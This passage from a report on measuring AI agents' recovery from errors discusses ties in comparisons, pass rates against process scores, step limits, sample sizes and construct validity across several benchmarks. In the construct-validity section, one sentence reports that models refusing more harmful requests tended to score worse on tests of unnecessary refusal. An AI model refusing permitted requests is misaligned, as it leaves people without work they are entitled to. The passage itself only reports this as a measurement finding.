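In both situations, the first response wins 18% of the time, the second wins 8%, and 74% of trials are ties. An evaluator who records only wins and ties can't tell whether recovery nearly always works or nearly always fails.

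More trials don't reveal the average success rate of two responses if only the first response's lead over the second is known. Suppose the first response now succeeds exactly when the second used to fail, and the second succeeds exactly when the first used to fail. Their success probabilities change from 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.2 and 0.1, and the average falls from 85% to 15%, but the first response's lead is the same after every round. The proof assumes that the two responses cost the same and that trials are independent.

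The problem also appears in practice. Xu and colleagues took 12 saved failures from the RecoveryBench benchmark and had three GPT-5.6 models try three responses eight times each. With one trial per response, two separate sets of GPT-5.6 Luna's runs agreed on the best response or responses 85.4% of the time, but the selected responses succeeded in only 1.4% of further runs. Whenever the two sets agreed, all the responses had tied because they failed in both sets.

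The low success rate is hard to interpret as poor recovery, because the score partly measures whether models can follow the response protocol. The three models broke that protocol in 487 of their 864 combined runs.

Agreement can also fall while performance stays the same. In one planning test, GPT-5.6 Terra's agreement fell from 40.4% to 8.3% as the number of trials per response rose from one to four, because more trials break ties. Its success rate stayed at about 76%. Xu and colleagues recommend reporting agreement alongside the share of comparisons in which everything failed, the success rate of the chosen response in new runs, and the average success rate of all responses.

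### High pass rates and low process scores

Success rates can also mislead if the standard for success is low. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) scores how agents recover as well as whether they finish. Each of its 10,626 cases contains a partly executed plan, the latest tool results and at least one error. The agent writes an analysis and an updated plan, and passes if it reaches the plan's final step within 40 rounds.

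The process score averages 15 items on whether the plan is sound, whether the analysis finds the cause of the error, and whether the changes are suitable. A model judge grades 13 of them. One of the other two is round efficiency, the smallest number of rounds needed divided by the number the agent used, with zero for a failure. These are results for six models on cases where the error occurred in the latest round:

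| Model | Pass rate | Process score | Round efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3% | 42.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 91.8% | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.2% | 51.5 | 42.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.7% | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 94.1% | 68.0 | 57.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.8% | 69.2 | 60.6 |

Every model tested passed more than 89% of these cases, but none had a process score above 70. On harder cases, which had errors from several rounds, the lowest pass rate was 88.8% and the highest process score was 66.9.

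Guan and colleagues conclude that high pass rates hide weaknesses. In one example, a tool returned nothing because an argument had the wrong type. The agent attributed the empty result to an earlier step and restarted the whole workflow, so the task took 18 rounds instead of 6. Wasted rounds were common even in the cases that agents passed, where Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 64% on round efficiency and GPT-4o mini about 40%.

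The rubric may also penalise harmless differences. The judge's instructions require strict scoring and, on some items, reserve full marks for an analysis that names specific parts of the plan or cites two separate pieces of evidence. An agent that corrects the argument equally well but doesn't explain itself in this way loses marks.

People using the same rubric as the judge gave the same mark about 81% of the time. This is evidence that the judge applied the rubric properly, but it doesn't show that the rubric measures recovery. The pass rate is also limited, because an agent can pass just by reaching the final step. And since a language model simulates the tools, a pass doesn't establish that the plan would work with real ones.

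To test the rubric, Guan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer answers with higher process scores. Its pass rate rose from 91.8% to 94.3%, and the share of its plans with an invalid structure fell from 10.3% to 5.9%, so the rubric measures something useful. Round efficiency also rose by about four points, but this is weaker evidence because the training score included efficiency.

The extra rounds are good evidence of inefficient recovery, but the low marks for diagnosis are not, because they may partly reflect how agents write. A better test would check whether lower-marked analyses of the same case lead to more failures or wasted rounds.

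Reporting a strict and a lenient score together can also reveal harmless differences from the reference tool calls. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measures whether an agent called exactly the reference tools and, separately, what share of those tools it called. An agent that calls every reference tool and makes one harmless extra call fails the first check but scores 100% on the second.

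### Floors, ceilings and step limits

In *SecondChance*, every model failed to correct the same 12 of the 57 errors with a known repair, even with guidance, so those 12 don't help show which model recovers best. Tasks that agents already complete can make a helpful change look harmful, because the change can cause new failures but has no existing ones to fix. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* tested its refresh on 93 tasks that the agent had completed without one. When the agent's information was already correct, 87 runs with the refresh succeeded and 6 failed.

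Even between these extremes, the starting level affects the result. Suppose a fault lowers one agent's success rate from 80% to 50% and another's from 10% to 4%. The first agent loses 30 points and the second only 6, but the first keeps 63% of its successes and the second 40%. Reporting only the drop in points therefore favours the weaker agent, so it is better to report each agent's success rates with and without the fault.

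A step limit can turn a successful recovery into a failure. If the weather task normally takes 12 calls, a limit of 15 doesn't affect runs without errors. But an agent that needs five extra calls to find the archive will run out of steps before it sends the report. The evaluator should count such runs separately and repeat them with a higher limit. Guan and colleagues set a limit of 40 rounds because most longer runs in early tests came from loops or misunderstandings of the task.

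Other parts of the harness can matter as much as the limit. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) moved a set of retail tasks to a shared harness. GPT-4o's score fell from 61.2% to 28.7%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from 20.0% to 55.7%.

### How many runs are enough

Repeating a task many times gives less information than it seems to, because the repetitions often have the same result. If each task has *m* runs and results on the same task have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* runs are worth about

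*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 20 weather tasks, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, 200 runs are worth only about 36.

*UndoBench* compared naive retrying with retrying that uses idempotency keys. Each method had 802 pairs with a successful clean run, and the keys raised the recovery rate from 42.8% to 53.5%. Because these results came from only 12 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0 to 24 points, compared with about 6 to 16 points if all the results had been independent. More runs of the same tasks would hardly narrow it, so the remedy is to add tasks.

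Detecting small differences takes many runs. Xu and colleagues use a cautious rule to identify the best of three responses. At a 5% risk of error, the rule requires about 60 runs per response when the observed lead is 40 percentage points, and about 960 when it is 10. An ordinary significance test requires fewer runs, but still about 390 per response for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points near a success rate of 50%.

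Evaluators also have to record which task each result came from. Shuffling the results between saved failures changed the conclusions of 4 or 6 of 48 comparisons, depending on the shuffling method, even though each response kept the same set of results.

### Whether the three capabilities are distinct

Even a precise score may lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. It recommends testing each part of a compound ability separately, testing formatting skills by themselves, and checking whether models fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

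One check on the separation is to compare scores across models. Two planning tests should rank models similarly, while a planning test and a recovery test should agree less. Theory should determine how much less, as *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends. For instance, planning should be more closely related to recovery from permanent failures than to retrying after a timeout.

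Broad capability labels often fail this check. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Model rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as rankings within each group agreed with each other. The method can detect a real difference, since models that refused more harmful requests tended to do worse on tests of unnecessary refusal. All the benchmarks were single-turn, so the study provides no direct evidence about agents.

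Similar scoring can also make different tests look related. In a subset of these benchmarks, using a model judge predicted similar rankings better than measuring the same concept did. Desai and colleagues found the same overall patterns in older and newer models. If a judge grades both plans and recoveries, the two scores may correlate partly because of the judge. To check for this, an evaluator could also measure planning by how much a supplied plan improves performance, and recovery by the final state.

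Epoch AI, a research organisation, found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one general component accounted for about half the variation in scores. A much weaker second component favoured agent tasks over vision and advanced maths, and Claude models scored highest on it. Correlations across finished models can't show whether one ability underlies many tasks or developers work on many separate abilities at once.

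Model size can also blur the separation, because larger models tend to do better on everything. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that what was taken for general ability often reflected model size. A statistical model that treated size and ability separately predicted scores on unseen tests better than one based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size. The same caution applies to ToolMaze, where recovery improved more slowly with model size than ordinary success did.

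A change in the order of two models is more informative than a high correlation. The simplest statistical model of ability, which Huang and colleagues tested on planning questions, gives the probability of a correct answer as

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*θ* − *b*)</sup>),

where *θ* is the model's ability and *b* the question's difficulty. A model with a higher *θ* has a better chance on every question. If one model is reliably better at planning and another at recovery, a single ability can't explain their results. But the difference may still lie in default behaviour, as when a warning helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 to recover from timeouts.

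Some studies test too few agents to show whether scores on different measures are related. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) reports that one agent recovered from 36% of its deviations from a human's route and completed 38% of its tasks, while another recovered from 31% and completed 36%. Each agent's two rates are close, but even unrelated measures would rank two agents in the same order half the time. *LiveMACE* (2026), which tested four models, found that Qwen3-Max was the worst at finding tools (0.736 out of 1), although 97.8% of its calls were valid. This is evidence that finding a tool and calling it are separate skills, but not that planning, persistence and recovery as a whole are separate.

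Interventions provide more direct evidence. On BFCL errors with a known repair, the models in *SecondChance* corrected 10 of 228 without help. Telling them there was an error, or where it was, made almost no difference, but guidance on the repair raised the number to 70. Most of these models evidently needed more help repairing the error than noticing it.

A fuller test would give the same agents each kind of help on each kind of task. If the capabilities are distinct, providing a plan should help most on tasks that require foresight, restating earlier results should help most on tasks that depend on them, and explaining the fault should help most on tasks with broken tools. If every kind of help raises every score by a similar amount, the gains may come from receiving any extra help rather than from its content.

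The scores should also predict failures on new tasks. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts whether an agent will complete an unfamiliar coding task by estimating separate abilities for its model and its harness. An evaluator could extend this approach with scores for planning, persistence and recovery.

Suppose two agents both complete 60% of ordinary tasks, but one scores higher on planning and the other on recovery. The first should do better when an agent has only two requests to get data for six weather stations, and the second should do better when the weather service keeps timing out. If the separate scores predict these results no better than the shared 60% completion rate does, they add no useful information about the two agents.
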